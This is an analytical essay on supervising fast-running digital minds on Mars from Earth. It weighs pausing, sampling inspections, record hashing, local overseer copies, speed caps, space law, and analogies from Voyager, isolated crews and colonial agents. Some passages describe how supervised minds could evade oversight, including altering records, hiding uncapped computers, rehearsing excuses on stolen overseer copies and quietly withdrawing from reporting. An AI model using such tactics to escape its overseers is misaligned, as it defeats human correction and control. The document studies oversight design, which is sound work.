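To pause a digital mind, a computer saves the mind's complete state and then stops running it, so the mind can later continue from the same thought. Deleting a mind means destroying the saved state and every other copy.

The proposed off-switches protect against misuse of AI chips and might not pause a mind safely. In Petrie's design, the chip develops faults when its licence lapses. These faults might corrupt the memory of a mind running on the chip, and most working memory is lost when the power goes off. The computer would need to save the mind to permanent storage beforehand, which is easier with a licence, whose expiry date is known in advance, than with a stop command that takes effect at once.

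A gentler design would slow the minds down before stopping them. Two of the proposals already allow for reduced performance, instead of a complete stop, after a licence lapses. If kilo-ems dropped to human speed when they lost contact, a two-week conjunction would cut them off from Earth for two subjective weeks instead of 38 years. They could also look after their equipment during that time. But the chips would have to enforce the lower speed, which is no easier than enforcing a stop.

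If the minds feel nothing, a mistaken stop would lose some work and might damage equipment they were running. If they matter morally, the harm depends mostly on whether they can start again. A paused mind doesn't suffer during the pause, and it doesn't lose the subjective years it would have lived, as long as somebody lets it live them later. It can still lose a great deal if others keep running. If Earth paused one kilo-em for two weeks while its friends kept running, they would be 38 years older when it came back. Pausing the whole settlement would avoid this, since no one would age while others were paused.

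A pause also leaves the minds defenceless. While paused, they exist only as stored data, which someone could copy or destroy. They can't object if nobody restarts them, and a pause that never ends has the same result as deletion.

Deleting minds by mistake would be far worse. If they matter as much as people, deleting a thousand with no backup would be as bad as killing a thousand people. A recent backup would greatly reduce the loss, but it would have to survive the same shutdown. Philosophers also disagree about whether a mind restored from a copy is the same person or a new one with the same memories.

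Reliable pausing would make the switch more effective as well as less cruel. Long licences delay real stops, but Earth has to issue them if a false stop might kill everyone. If a false stop only pauses them, Earth can issue short licences and accept some mistakes. If faults in the link caused one false stop a month, kilo-ems would be paused about once every 83 subjective years and would experience nothing during the pause.

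A fault such as a broken receiver on Mars could still make a pause permanent. Even if Earth kept sending valid licences, the minds would shut down because no renewals would get through, and those shut down would include the ones who could have repaired the receiver. Spacecraft designers guard against a similar problem with software that tries to restore contact by itself. A settlement would need something like it, perhaps a simple repair robot that needs no licence and can't run a mind.

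## Can supervision from Earth keep up from day to day?

People on Earth could supervise a large settlement of fast minds only by reading a small sample of what the minds did and correcting most mistakes long afterwards. Supervision takes more work than attestation or a kill switch, because someone has to read what the minds have done, judge whether it was acceptable and tell them what to change.

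The amount of reading depends on how many minds there are and how fast they run. In each hour by the clock, *N* minds with a speedup of *s* live through

*N* × *s* mind-hours

A thousand kilo-ems therefore produce a million mind-hours every hour. If a human inspector can review one mind-hour per hour, watching all of them takes a million inspectors on duty at all times, or about 4.2 million people working 40-hour weeks. That number is the same however far the minds are from Earth.

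### How much can a link from Mars carry?

Distance limits how many records the inspectors can receive. The best measurements come from a laser transmitter that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tested on Psyche, a spacecraft on its way to an asteroid beyond Mars. JPL's *NASA's Laser Comms Demo Makes Deep Space Record, Completes First Phase* reports a sustained 6.25 megabits a second in June 2024 from 390 million kilometres away, almost as far as Mars ever gets from Earth. NASA says the laser sent 25 megabits a second from about 225 million kilometres. NASA designed it to be 10 to 100 times faster than the best deep-space radio, which suggests that radio would carry between 0.06 and 0.6 megabits a second from the farther point.

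Supervision from Earth is much easier at the Moon's distance. *Retrofitting FSO Systems in Existing RF Infrastructure* (2021) reports a 2013 test in which a laser link with a satellite in lunar orbit reached 622 megabits a second down to Earth and 20 up to the satellite.

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second. A rough minimum for a record of what a kilo-em does is therefore 10,000 bits per second of clock time. A copy of the mind itself would be far larger, taking up 100 terabytes at one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses.

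| Link to Earth | Megabits a second | Kilo-ems whose behaviour it could carry | Time to send one mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, Moon | 622 | 62,000 | 15 days |
| Laser, 225 million km | 25 | 2,500 | 1 year |
| Laser, 390 million km | 6.25 | 625 | 4 years |
| Radio, 390 million km (inferred) | 0.06 to 0.6 | 6 to 62 | 41 to 410 years |

These figures assume that the link works all day, which Psyche's did not. According to JPL's *Deep Space Optical Communications (DSOC)*, the whole experiment returned 13.6 terabits, which a continuous link at 6.25 megabits a second would deliver in 25 days. A settlement using radio would also have to share NASA's antennas, and the IEEE Photonics Society's *IEEE Study Presents Operational Results from NASA’s Deep Space Optical Communications Project* warns that these could become a bottleneck as missions produce more data.

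Getting down to ten bits a second also requires almost perfect compression. A plain-text transcript of someone talking takes about 120 bits a second, and modest video might take a million. When Mars is near its farthest from Earth, sending video of just nine minutes of one kilo-em's subjective day would use the laser's entire capacity.

If Earth monitored only the minds' behaviour, the number of inspectors would limit it before bandwidth did. The 625 kilo-ems in the table would keep 625,000 inspectors busy at once. Software on Earth could read that much, but it couldn't examine the minds, because transmitting a copy of just one would take four years. Disks sent on a seven-month flight would arrive sooner. Anyone who wants to search the minds' memories will have to do it on Mars.

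### What samples and summaries would show

Suppose Earth employs 1,000 inspectors who each read eight mind-hours a day. A thousand kilo-ems produce 24 million mind-hours a day, so the inspectors read one hour in 3,000. If they choose the hours at random, they get a good picture of common behaviour. An activity that takes up 1 per cent of the minds' time would appear in about 80 of the 8,000 hours, enough to estimate its frequency to within about a fifth.

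Rare events are much easier to miss. If inspectors read a fraction *f* of all mind-hours, and a forbidden project takes up *k* of them, the chance of reading at least one hour of it is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If ten minds meet for an hour to plan something, the chance that the inspector sees any of it is 0.3 per cent. If the same ten work on it for a subjective year, at 2,000 hours each, the chance is 99.9 per cent. But the inspector would have to recognise the project from a single hour. The subjective year also takes less than nine hours of clock time, so the work might be over before the next shift starts.

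Residents might also rewrite a record once they knew that Earth had asked for it. To prevent this, the settlement's computers could send Earth a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of all the records each hour, before Earth chose which ones to read. The hash would be only a few hundred bits long, so even a poor radio link could carry it. Earth could use it to check that nobody had changed the records later, but would still have to rely on approved software having made them for assurance that they were true to begin with.

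Summaries cover everything in less detail. If a program on Mars wrote one page about each mind's subjective day, it would produce a million pages a day, enough to occupy about 2,000 inspectors reading a page a minute. One page per subjective month would need only about 70 inspectors. The program might leave out something important, by mistake or because someone has tampered with it. Inspectors could estimate how often this happens by comparing randomly chosen hours with their summaries, so the two methods work better together.

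Neither method makes corrections arrive sooner. If the decision takes an hour, kilo-ems on Mars still wait up to 73 subjective days to hear that they have done something wrong.

### What the law requires

A government that let a company build such a settlement would have a legal duty to supervise it. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, reprinted in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, requires private activities in space to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Under Article VIII, a state that registers an object launched into space keeps jurisdiction and control over it and its personnel, even on another planet. It is unclear whether digital minds would count as personnel or as part of the machine, but the registering state would have jurisdiction over their computer either way.

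Article VIII doesn't clearly cover computers that the residents built from Martian materials, because nobody launched them. Article VI might cover them if they were part of a company's activities and some state was responsible for the company.

Lawyers disagree about how far a state is responsible for what its private companies do in space. According to Stotler's *Interpretation as Creation* (2025), most scholars accept the space lawyer Bin Cheng's reading, under which the state is directly responsible. Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, argues that "national activities" in Article VI means only activities that general international law would already attribute to the state. On that reading, a state must authorise and supervise its companies, but their breaches are not automatically its own. Stotler thinks the usual rules of interpretation can support either view.

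In *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Jack Wright Nelson expects Cheng's and Schmeichel's readings to have similar results, because a state that fails to detect a violation can be accused of failing to supervise. Delay could make the results differ. If kilo-ems on Mars broke the treaty, Cheng's reading would make the state responsible before the news reached Earth, however good its inspectors were. Under Schmeichel's reading, the dispute would be over whether the state had supervised them well enough.

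### Would late or automated supervision count?

The treaty doesn't define "continuing". In its *Recommendations on national legislation* (2013), the UN General Assembly suggested on-site inspections or a general reporting requirement, but noted that this was not an authoritative interpretation. Takeuchi (2020), in *Implications of State Authorization and Continuous Supervision for Contemporary Space Activities*, compared Japan, France and the United States and found that all three use licences, but that there is no consensus on what conditions a licence should include. Takeuchi warns of "license shopping", in which operators pick the country with the easiest rules. A company that wanted to run very fast minds would have an obvious reason to do this.

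The United States is working out how it might supervise some space activities with a light touch. In March, the Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) proposed a voluntary certificate for activities that existing rules don't clearly cover, including orbital data centres and work on the Moon. Supervision could consist of limited reporting and periodic attestations, which seem to be statements by the company rather than signed evidence from a chip. Officials would look more closely if the activity changed materially or there were credible signs of a breach.

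The Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification* reports that the office chose four participants for a pilot in November 2026. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) doubts that the scheme is a complete solution. The office would normally have up to 120 days to decide on an application, so kilo-ems who needed a new certificate to change their plans could wait 329 subjective years.

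Some American lawyers think the treaty demands even less. Ground Based Space Matters' *By the Outer Space Treaty’s Own Terms, The U.S. Complies* (2016) argues that Article VI is not self-executing, meaning it doesn't bind private companies until Congress passes a law to apply it, and that each country may decide how to comply. Montgomery's *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity* (2018) argues that regulators can't use Article VI as grounds for stopping a private mission.

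Late supervision would therefore probably satisfy the treaty. States already accept periodic reports, and SpaceX will have to send the FCC only two a year for its data-centre satellites. A commenter on Nelson's article, Márquez Carrasco, reads Article VI as requiring due diligence, meaning reasonable and proportionate measures. No such measure could remove the light-speed delay. But a government would know about the delay before it licensed the settlement, and could reasonably refuse the licence or limit how fast the minds ran.

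Automated supervision has weaker legal support. Martin and Freeland hold that the duty to supervise still applies when a private space activity uses AI. Long (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and State Responsibility under the Outer Space Treaty*, goes further, arguing that Article VI strongly implies human oversight or approval of at least some decisions by intelligent space objects. Software that read a million mind-hours and passed the suspicious ones to a person would fit that view, but an AI that supervised without any human involvement probably wouldn't.

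Long also thinks that states could escape Article VIII by not registering their intelligent machines. The Registration Convention of 1975 would make this harder, because it obliges its members to register what they launch.

It may not be clear which state has to supervise. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) describes a hypothetical satellite operated from one country that relies on AI from a second, a cloud server in a third and a data centre in a fourth. One member of its working group argued that the software developer's state could be responsible, since it may be the only one able to supervise updates, while others preferred the state that deploys and controls the machine. For minds on Mars, the developer's state might understand the emulator best but have no legal power over the computer running it.

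### Overseers who live beside the minds

Earth could avoid the delay by stationing overseers on Mars who run as fast as the residents. They could read, judge and correct within the same subjective hour, and search memories that would take years to send to Earth. If the overseers run on the same kind of hardware as the residents, having one for every 20 residents would add 5 per cent to the computing needed, and watching every resident all the time would double it.

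Keeping the overseers loyal is the hard part. Over subjective decades, they might befriend the residents, adopt their opinions or start to enjoy being in charge. Human colonial governors did all of these things within a single lifetime.

Organisations on Earth often rotate staff so that they don't get too attached to a place. A kilo-em completes a three-year posting in 26 hours of Earth time, so Earth would need to send new overseers almost every day, and the link rates in the table are too slow for that. The practical way to rotate overseers is to store a trusted original on Mars and restore a new copy from it whenever a posting ends.

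Restored copies would also be easier to verify than a mind that keeps running. The stored original doesn't change, so its fingerprint could go on Earth's approved list, and attestation could then show that each overseer started out as the mind Earth chose. If every copy ran for only one subjective day, each would have only that day in which to change.

Hanson calls copies like these "spurs". They start at the beginning of a workday and retire or end when it finishes. He expects ems to regard an ending as something they choose not to remember, rather than as death. Earth would rely heavily on that attitude, because one post filled this way at *s* = 1,000 would go through 1,000 overseers per calendar day. People who think each copy has its own claim to keep living would find this monstrous. Letting the copies retire and run very slowly would be kinder, but their memories would quickly fill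 up storage.

An inspector's lack of memory is also a weakness. Someone on Mars would have to write a briefing for each copy. The residents would remember every previous visit and could learn which excuses worked. If they stole a copy, they could practise on it in private. Earth could make this harder by storing many different originals and choosing among them at random, but it would then have to vet them all.

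Cross-checks are also more useful when overseers are copied from different originals. If each overseer has a 10 per cent chance of covering up a violation, three who decide independently will all cover it up one time in a thousand. Three copies of one overseer, given the same excuse, could all accept it, so the chance would stay near 10 per cent. Hanson adds that ems would trust copies of the same person more than people now trust their families, and that suppressing favouritism among them would take strong policies. An overseer should therefore not be a copy of anyone it watches, or of the colleague who checks its work.

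Hanson also suggests police copies that study private information and report only legal violations. His stricter version is a "safe", a sealed computer that runs copies and outputs only one bit, such as yes or no. If a police copy inspected each kilo-em every subjective day, inspecting a thousand kilo-ems would produce a million yes-or-no answers per Earth day. The laser could send them in a fifth of a second, and the residents would keep most of their privacy.

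A "no violation" answer doesn't show whether the inspection was any good. Earth could find out by testing the same original at home with staged violations. If the original caught all of 300, Earth could be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than about 1 in 100 violations of that kind. At one test per subjective day and *s* = 1,000, this would take about seven hours. Hanson expects ems to agree to simulated tests that they can't tell from reality, which would give them a reason to behave well whenever something unusual happened. But a settlement that had spent subjective centuries developing its own slang and politics would be hard to simulate convincingly on Earth.

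Earth would also have to decide what the overseers may do. If they can only report, every correction still has to come from Earth. If they can delete minds, one corrupt overseer could do terrible harm before anyone on Earth heard about it. Letting them pause a mind until Earth reviews the case seems a reasonable compromise, as long as they can't copy or alter it during the pause.

### A speed cap

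The other remedy is to slow the minds down until Earth can keep up. If Earth wants its correction to arrive within a subjective time *T* after a report leaves, the speedup can be at most

*s* ≤ *T* ÷ (2*d*/*c* + *D*)

where *D* is the time Earth takes to decide. The table gives the caps for a *T* of one subjective day.

| Where the minds are | Instant decision | One-hour decision | Six-hour decision |
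|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 34,000 | 24 | 4.0 |
| Mars, nearest | 232 | 22 | 3.9 |
| Mars, farthest | 32 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Jupiter | 13 to 22 | 9 to 12 | 3.1 to 3.4 |
| Neptune | about 3 | 2.5 to 2.7 | 1.6 to 1.7 |

Distance matters a great deal if Earth decides instantly, but much less if each decision takes an hour. A one-hour decision would also limit minds on Earth to 24 times human speed, so a government that imposed this cap on the Moon would have trouble justifying an exemption for its own data centres. If decisions took longer than a day, minds everywhere would have to run slower than humans.

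The cap rises in proportion to *T*. If a decision takes one hour and *T* is 30 subjective days, the cap would be about 720 on the Moon and 413 on Mars at its farthest. A subjective month's wait might be acceptable for a dispute over accounts but far too long for mind-theft.

A speed cap for minds on Mars would also have to allow for solar conjunction, when the Sun interrupts contact with Earth for two weeks. To experience that silence as no more than one day, the minds would have to slow to about a fourteenth of human speed. A relay around the Sun would let them run at roughly 26 times human speed if supervisors on Earth decided instantly, or 13 times if each decision took an hour.

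Running the minds at 24 times human speed instead of 1,000 would slow any work that one mind or a small team has to do in sequence. A program of work that takes 50 subjective years would be ready in just over two years instead of 18 days. The minds would also experience only about a fortieth as much before their hardware wore out.

The settlement could make up much of the lost output by running more minds. Hanson estimates that the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed. If so, the processors for 1,000 kilo-ems could instead run about 42,000 minds at 24 times human speed, although these would need 42 times as much memory. The total would still be a million mind-hours an hour, so the inspectors would have just as much to read. Reducing that volume would require a limit on *N* × *s*, since a speed cap alone shortens only the subjective delay.

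A less burdensome rule would delay what the minds send out instead of slowing their thoughts. Earth could quarantine software and designs from the settlement until someone had reviewed them. This would help against dangerous code, and Earth could enforce much of the quarantine at its own receivers. It would not protect a mind that someone on Mars was mistreating.

### How Earth could check a speed cap

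Earth would need to know how fast each mind was running. Power use and operation counts show only roughly how much thinking is happening in total, so one kilo-em and a thousand minds at human speed could give the same reading. Hanson says that speed-weighted voting, in which faster ems get more votes, would require intrusive monitoring, and a cap would need much the same measurements.

Timing the minds' answers wouldn't reliably show how fast they run either. A quick reply to a hard question shows that a mind is fast, but a slow reply is inconclusive because a fast mind can wait before answering.

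Attestation could show that the emulator was enforcing the cap, and supervisors could compare each mind's subjective hours in the emulator's records with an independent clock. Neither check would help with a hidden computer or one that the residents had tampered with.

Another possibility is hardware that can't easily go faster, such as a neuromorphic chip. If engineers ever managed to run a mind on such a chip, they could build the chip to run at 20 times human speed, and inspectors could measure its speed before launch. The residents would then have to replace the chip to break the cap, which is harder than changing a setting.

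Inspectors could also visit. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other member states, on a basis of reciprocity, but it doesn't cover computers in orbit. Visitors must also give reasonable advance notice. With a month's notice, minds obeying a cap of 14 times human speed would have over a year of subjective time to prepare. Minds that had broken the cap and were running at 1,000 times human speed would have 82 subjective years to hide the evidence.

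## What happened when spacecraft, crews and colonies were run across long delays?

Engineers have repaired distant spacecraft by radio, flight controllers have worked with crews who waited minutes for each answer, and kings and companies have governed overseas territories by letter. These cases are better evidence about working with slow replies than about minds that run fast.

### Repairing Voyager 1

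In November 2023, Voyager 1 began sending a steady radio signal with no usable data in it. NASA reported in *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer* that the spacecraft was still receiving and carrying out commands. The problem was in the flight data system, the computer that packages instrument readings before a separate unit sends them to Earth. That unit was repeating one pattern of ones and zeros. Restarting the computer didn't help. A command took 22.5 hours to arrive, so engineers had to wait 45 hours to see the result of anything they tried.

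On 1 March 2024, Voyager 1's engineers sent a command called a "poke", which prompted the computer to try different parts of its software to see if it could get around a damaged section. The reply reached Earth on 3 March in a format the team didn't recognise. According to NASA, engineers started decoding it on 7 March and found on 10 March that it contained a copy of the computer's entire memory. They compared this with a copy from before the fault. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* (2024) reported that about 3 per cent of the memory was corrupted, probably because a single chip had failed. The chip may have worn out after 46 years or been hit by a particle from space.

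Nobody could replace the chip, so the engineers moved the affected code to other parts of the memory. Readable data came back on 20 April, according to Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026), and normal science resumed by June.

The five months before readable data returned were long enough for about 80 consecutive 45-hour exchanges, so the delay accounts for only part of the time. The engineers also had to consult documents their predecessors had written decades earlier and predict what each command would do before they risked sending it. The poke and its reply spent two days in transit, and the team then took another week to identify what it had received. A kilo-em would experience the five months as more than four centuries.

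The repair also depended on Voyager 1 staying much the same while people studied it. The memory copy that arrived in March still described the computer well in April. A settlement of kilo-ems would live through more than 130 years in those seven weeks, and a diagnosis of its problems might be out of date by the end.

### Machines that act when Earth is silent

Controllers can't protect Voyager 1 from a sudden fault, so it carries fault-protection software that responds to certain problems without a command from Earth. On 16 October 2024, controllers told the spacecraft to turn on a heater. Voyager 1 should have had plenty of power for this, but the command triggered the fault protection. The team learned of the problem two days later, when Deep Space Network antennas couldn't find the spacecraft's signal. They guessed correctly that the software had changed the signal by lowering the data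 rate to save power, and they found the signal later that day.

On 19 October the signal disappeared again. The team suspected that the fault protection had turned off the main transmitter and switched to a much fainter one, which Voyager 1 had not used since 1981. NASA was not certain its antennas could detect the fainter signal from so far away, but they did. The team decided to leave the main transmitter off until they knew what had triggered the shutdown.

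The software had protected the spacecraft by weakening its link to Earth. Controllers could work out what it had done because it followed fixed rules that engineers had written in advance. They would have much more trouble guessing what a group of minds had done during two days without contact.

Many spacecraft also carry a command-loss timer, which restarts its countdown whenever a valid command arrives. If the timer reaches zero, the software treats the silence as a fault on board and works through a list of remedies, such as switching to a spare receiver or pointing the antenna back at Earth. With an expiring permission, silence from Earth stops the machine instead. A settlement could use both, with the timer set to trigger attempts to restore the link well before the permission lapses.

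Voyager 2's software switches to a spare receiver if no command arrives within a set time, whether the main receiver has broken or controllers have forgotten to send one. In April 1978, controllers sent no commands for about a week and the software made the switch, but the spare turned out to have a fault that limited it to a narrow band of frequencies. Soon after the software switched back, the main receiver failed for good, and Voyager 2 has relied on the faulty spare ever since. Engineers later stored a basic programme of observations on board so that the spacecraft could carry out a planetary flyby even if it never received another command.

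Voyager 1 has gone silent twice more this autumn. Its signal was missing on 18 and 19 October, and NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that it returned on 20 October, before the team had sent any commands to fix the problem. One group of thrusters had gone offline, and the fault protection system had switched to their backups. Engineers were still investigating why.

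The second silence has not ended. According to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026), the team noticed on 14 November that the spacecraft had stopped sending data. The antennas still pick up its carrier, the radio wave on which the data is normally encoded. Tangermann (2026), in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, reported on 2 December that NASA's latest update, from 27 November, gave no cause and mentioned no repair. NASA indicated the work could take months, as it did in 2023 and 2024. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, told Foust she was confident the data would return.

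The empty signal still gives engineers some information. Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026) points out that a signal can arrive only if the antenna is aimed at Earth and the transmitter is working. NASA used the signal and the spacecraft's calculated path to confirm that Voyager 1 had passed one light-day from Earth on 18 November. Engineers therefore know almost exactly where it is, but very little about what its computers are doing. An overseer of distant minds could be in the same position if the minds' computers kept transmitting a signal but stopped sending reports.

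These cases are good evidence that people can keep a machine working when signals take two days to make the round trip. They are much weaker evidence that people could control a distant mind, which, unlike Voyager 1, might have reasons to resist a repair or hide a fault.

### What a short delay did to astronauts

Astronauts can resent mission control and choose what to tell it. *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes an experiment in which three astronauts and 18 people on the ground carried out ten tasks together, from weekly cleaning to replacing broken equipment. Six tasks had normal communication. In the other four, every voice call, text and video took an extra 50 seconds each way. NASA's operations staff suggested 50 seconds as long enough for the study and short enough to keep the station safe.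 Kilo-ems on a satellite 15,000 kilometres up would experience the same delay.

*NASA is laser-focused on deep space communication* (Dunn, 2015) reports that the astronauts' mood fell during the delayed tasks, which also took longer. They got frustrated when either side had to ask a follow-up question, since every clarification required another round trip. More freedom to make their own decisions improved their mood and performance, and they talked to each other more. One astronaut somewhat regretted this, because crews treat people on the ground as colleagues and sometimes as friends, and those relationships suffered.

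Three astronauts are too few to give reliable estimates, and most of the delayed tasks differed from the undelayed ones. Kintz and Palinkas were mainly testing whether such an experiment was practical on a working space station. The astronauts told them that there were too few tasks and that some needed hardly any contact with the ground.

The experiment also left the station's telemetry (its automatic readings) undelayed, so controllers could still monitor the equipment as usual. The study therefore tested the effects of delay on conversation, but not on supervision. Parisi and colleagues give an example of supervision that a delay would disrupt. On Apollo 16, a controller watching a moonwalk by video noticed loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and told the other astronaut to secure them before they caught on something. With a long enough delay, the warning would arrive after the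 straps had caught.

A shorter delay is not always easier for the people on the ground. *Tactical Scientific Decision-Making during Crewed Astrobiology Mars Missions* describes a field test in which a support team advised a crew on where to collect samples. When messages took 15 minutes each way, the team had less opportunity to influence the crew directly. When they took five minutes, the team felt better connected to the crew but made more frantic decisions as it tried to steer them. Officials on Earth might likewise make their worst decisions about minds that are just close enough to interfere with.

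### Did isolated crews report less and decide more?

Space agencies have also shut crews in sealed habitats on Earth for months and delayed their messages. The longest experiment was Mars-500 in Moscow. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* describes six men who lived in a 550-cubic-metre habitat from June 2010 to November 2011. They could use only email and video messages, which took up to 20 minutes to arrive, according to *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement*.

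The crew gradually told mission control less about their needs and problems and made more decisions alone. Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021), in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, say that once the men had settled in, they realised they could solve problems without harming the mission. Mission control then sometimes knew too little about what was happening to give practical advice. Both sides grew dissatisfied with their exchanges and began to rely on assumptions about what the other thought. The researchers call this "detachment" and saw it most clearly during and after a simulated complete loss of communication.

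Supolkina and colleagues looked for the same effect in SIRIUS-19, a simulated Moon mission in which three women and three men spent 120 days in the same facility in 2019. For most of that time, messages took five minutes each way. In the first and last ten days, the crew could telephone mission control with no delay.

| | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Undelayed calls | 320 | 34 |
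| Total length | 11 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |

The crew also sent fewer video messages, down from 200 in the first week to between 115 and 120 a week near the end, and mentioned problems and requests less often. Mission control sent 1,035 text messages, mostly formal instructions for the day's procedures, and the crew sent 145.

A longer NASA simulation offers less evidence on this question so far. In the first mission of CHAPEA (Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog), described in NASA's *Voyagers of Mars*, four volunteers spent 378 days in a 3D-printed habitat in Texas. One of the investigators later told Texas Standard, in *Back on ‘Earth’*, that delays of up to 22 minutes had forced the crew to work "fairly autonomously". The team was still analysing the data and wanted to find out when crews need help with that autonomy. The interview included no figures on whether the crew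 reported less as the months passed.

The crews of Mars-500 and SIRIUS-19 told mission control less, and the Mars-500 researchers also saw more independent decisions. Two experiments with twelve people in total are too few to show how common this is. All twelve were volunteers on a mission with a fixed end date, and none had much to gain from defying mission control.

### Delay or isolation?

The SIRIUS-19 crew made about 90 per cent fewer telephone calls in the last ten days than in the first ten. Calls were undelayed in both periods, so the drop is hard to attribute to delay. Delay could still have contributed if three months of slow messages had got the crew used to managing without help. But they had also learned their jobs by then, and they may simply have been tired.

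Learning seems to have mattered, because in both experiments contact with mission control rose again for a while when the crews simulated a landing, which was new and difficult work. Supolkina and colleagues also point out that the habitat's routines were more standard than those on a real space station, with less technical maintenance, so the crew needed specialists less. Neither experiment had a comparison group that lived in isolation without a delay.

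Some earlier isolation studies could help fill that gap. *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions*, a review of research on simulated missions, covers three in which crews communicated with the ground under much the same conditions as crews on the Russian space station Mir. These missions differed in length, crew and work, so a comparison with Mars-500 would be rough. The review also looked at open conflict in eight teams and found no consistent trend over time. No team reported more than six conflicts a month with either crewmates or mission control, so crews seem to grow distant from the ground without necessarily coming into open conflict with it.

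*Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes a 2012 NASA experiment that tested delay without long isolation. Experienced astronauts and flight controllers worked through a two-hour schedule of 12 activities in a mock spacecraft. They repeated it with different delays, with and without equipment failures and medical emergencies. When the delay rose from 50 seconds to five minutes each way, both sides found it harder to coordinate, and crews using ordinary tools reported a heavier workload. But they completed only about one fewer activity on average, and the total amount of voice traffic didn't noticeably change.

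In a second set of runs, the crews had text messaging, a shared display that tracked their progress, and software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Voice traffic fell at both delays, by more than the text messages could account for. One astronaut completed a procedure the software had recommended before the ground confirmed it. The better tools therefore made the crews more independent and the delay less important.

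The voice figures include controllers talking to each other, which could have hidden a change in conversation between the crew and the ground. The two-hour runs were also too short to show habits that take months to form.

The evidence fits a simple account in which a crew consults the ground when the answer is worth the wait. On this account, crews ask less when the delay is longer, and also when they have the skill and tools to manage without help. Both effects would apply to fast minds, which would also have far more time to acquire the skill. If a group of kilo-ems withdrew at the same subjective pace as the SIRIUS-19 crew, the withdrawal would take less than three hours on Earth.

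### Empires run by letter

Colonial governments are the only example of people ruling large, lasting populations across delays of weeks or months. Kilo-ems would experience waits as long as some familiar journeys of the sailing age and shortly after.

| Where the kilo-ems are | Subjective delay, one way | Similar journey for a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Mars, nearest | 2 days | London to Edinburgh by mail coach, 1830s |
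| Mars, farthest | 15.5 days | Bristol to New York by early steamship, 1838 |
| Jupiter | 23 to 37 days | North America to Britain under sail |
| Neptune | 166 to 181 days | England to India around the Cape of Good Hope |

When Mars is farthest from Earth, kilo-ems there would wait about as long for an answer from Earth as a sailing ship took to cross the Atlantic. Near Neptune, they would wait about as long as a fast voyage to India and back. If delay were the only obstacle, governing minds on Mars from Earth would be easier than governing Mexico from Spain was in 1600.

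Spain ruled Mexico from 1521 to 1821, partly by letting its officials disobey orders. A viceroy who thought an order unjust or badly informed could declare "I obey but do not execute", which acknowledged the king's authority but suspended the order while he wrote back to explain. The historian John Leddy Phelan argued in 1960 that this arrangement made the empire flexible. The king's orders often conflicted, officials chose which to apply, and the king could still punish them later for choosing badly.

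In 1542 Charles V issued the New Laws, which would have stopped settlers from leaving their grants of Indigenous tribute and labour to their heirs. In Mexico, officials suspended the most contentious parts and the settlers sent representatives to Spain. In Peru, Viceroy Blasco Núñez Vela insisted on enforcing the laws, and the settlers rebelled. The king withdrew the ban on inheritance in October 1545, but the news could not have reached Núñez Vela by January 1546, when the rebels killed him in battle while he was still fighting to enforce it.

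The Crown recovered Peru by sending Pedro de la Gasca, a priest who could act without waiting for instructions from Spain. He had demanded and received almost unlimited powers, including authority to pardon the rebels. He won over many of them with pardons, defeated the rest in 1548, and went home when he had finished. Earth might station the same kind of local overseer on Mars.

Spain's usual checks on its officials were slower. When an official's term ended, a judge held a public review in which anyone could bring complaints. High courts called audiencias advised the viceroys, heard appeals against them and reported to Spain separately, so the king didn't depend on a single account. How well these checks worked depended on who ran them. The historians Mark Burkholder and D. S. Chandler traced the careers of the men appointed to the American audiencias between 1687 and 1808. Until 1750,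 the Crown often sold the posts to raise money, many of them to men born in America with local interests. After it stopped selling them, it regained much of its control. Letters from Peru still took months to arrive, so the Crown regained that control mainly by choosing different men.

### The East India Company's agents

The English East India Company faced a longer delay and had less authority than a king. Its captains were supposed to carry the Company's goods, but many stayed in Asia to trade between ports for their own profit. In a 2006 study of 4,572 of the Company's voyages between 1601 and 1833, the sociologists Emily Erikson and Peter Bearman found that this misconduct had connected Asian ports into a dense trading network that the directors in London had never planned. The delay allowed the captains to disobey, and the Company gained better trade routes as a result.

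Besides giving orders, the Company let its agents in India trade privately, and in 2005 the economic historian Santhi Hejeebu argued that this kept them reasonably loyal. An agent could make far more from private trade than from his salary, but he needed his position with the Company to do it, so dismissal was a serious threat even if the letter took six months to arrive.

The East India Company did not stop its agents from conquering India. An Act of Parliament in 1784 declared that schemes of conquest in India were against the nation's wishes. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, then fought a series of wars and greatly enlarged the Company's territory. The directors objected to the cost, but Wellesley stayed in office until 1805. By then, giving the territory back would have required a new decision that few people in London wanted to make. An agent who acts first can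 leave a distant authority to choose between accepting the result and undoing it.

### What the telegraph changed

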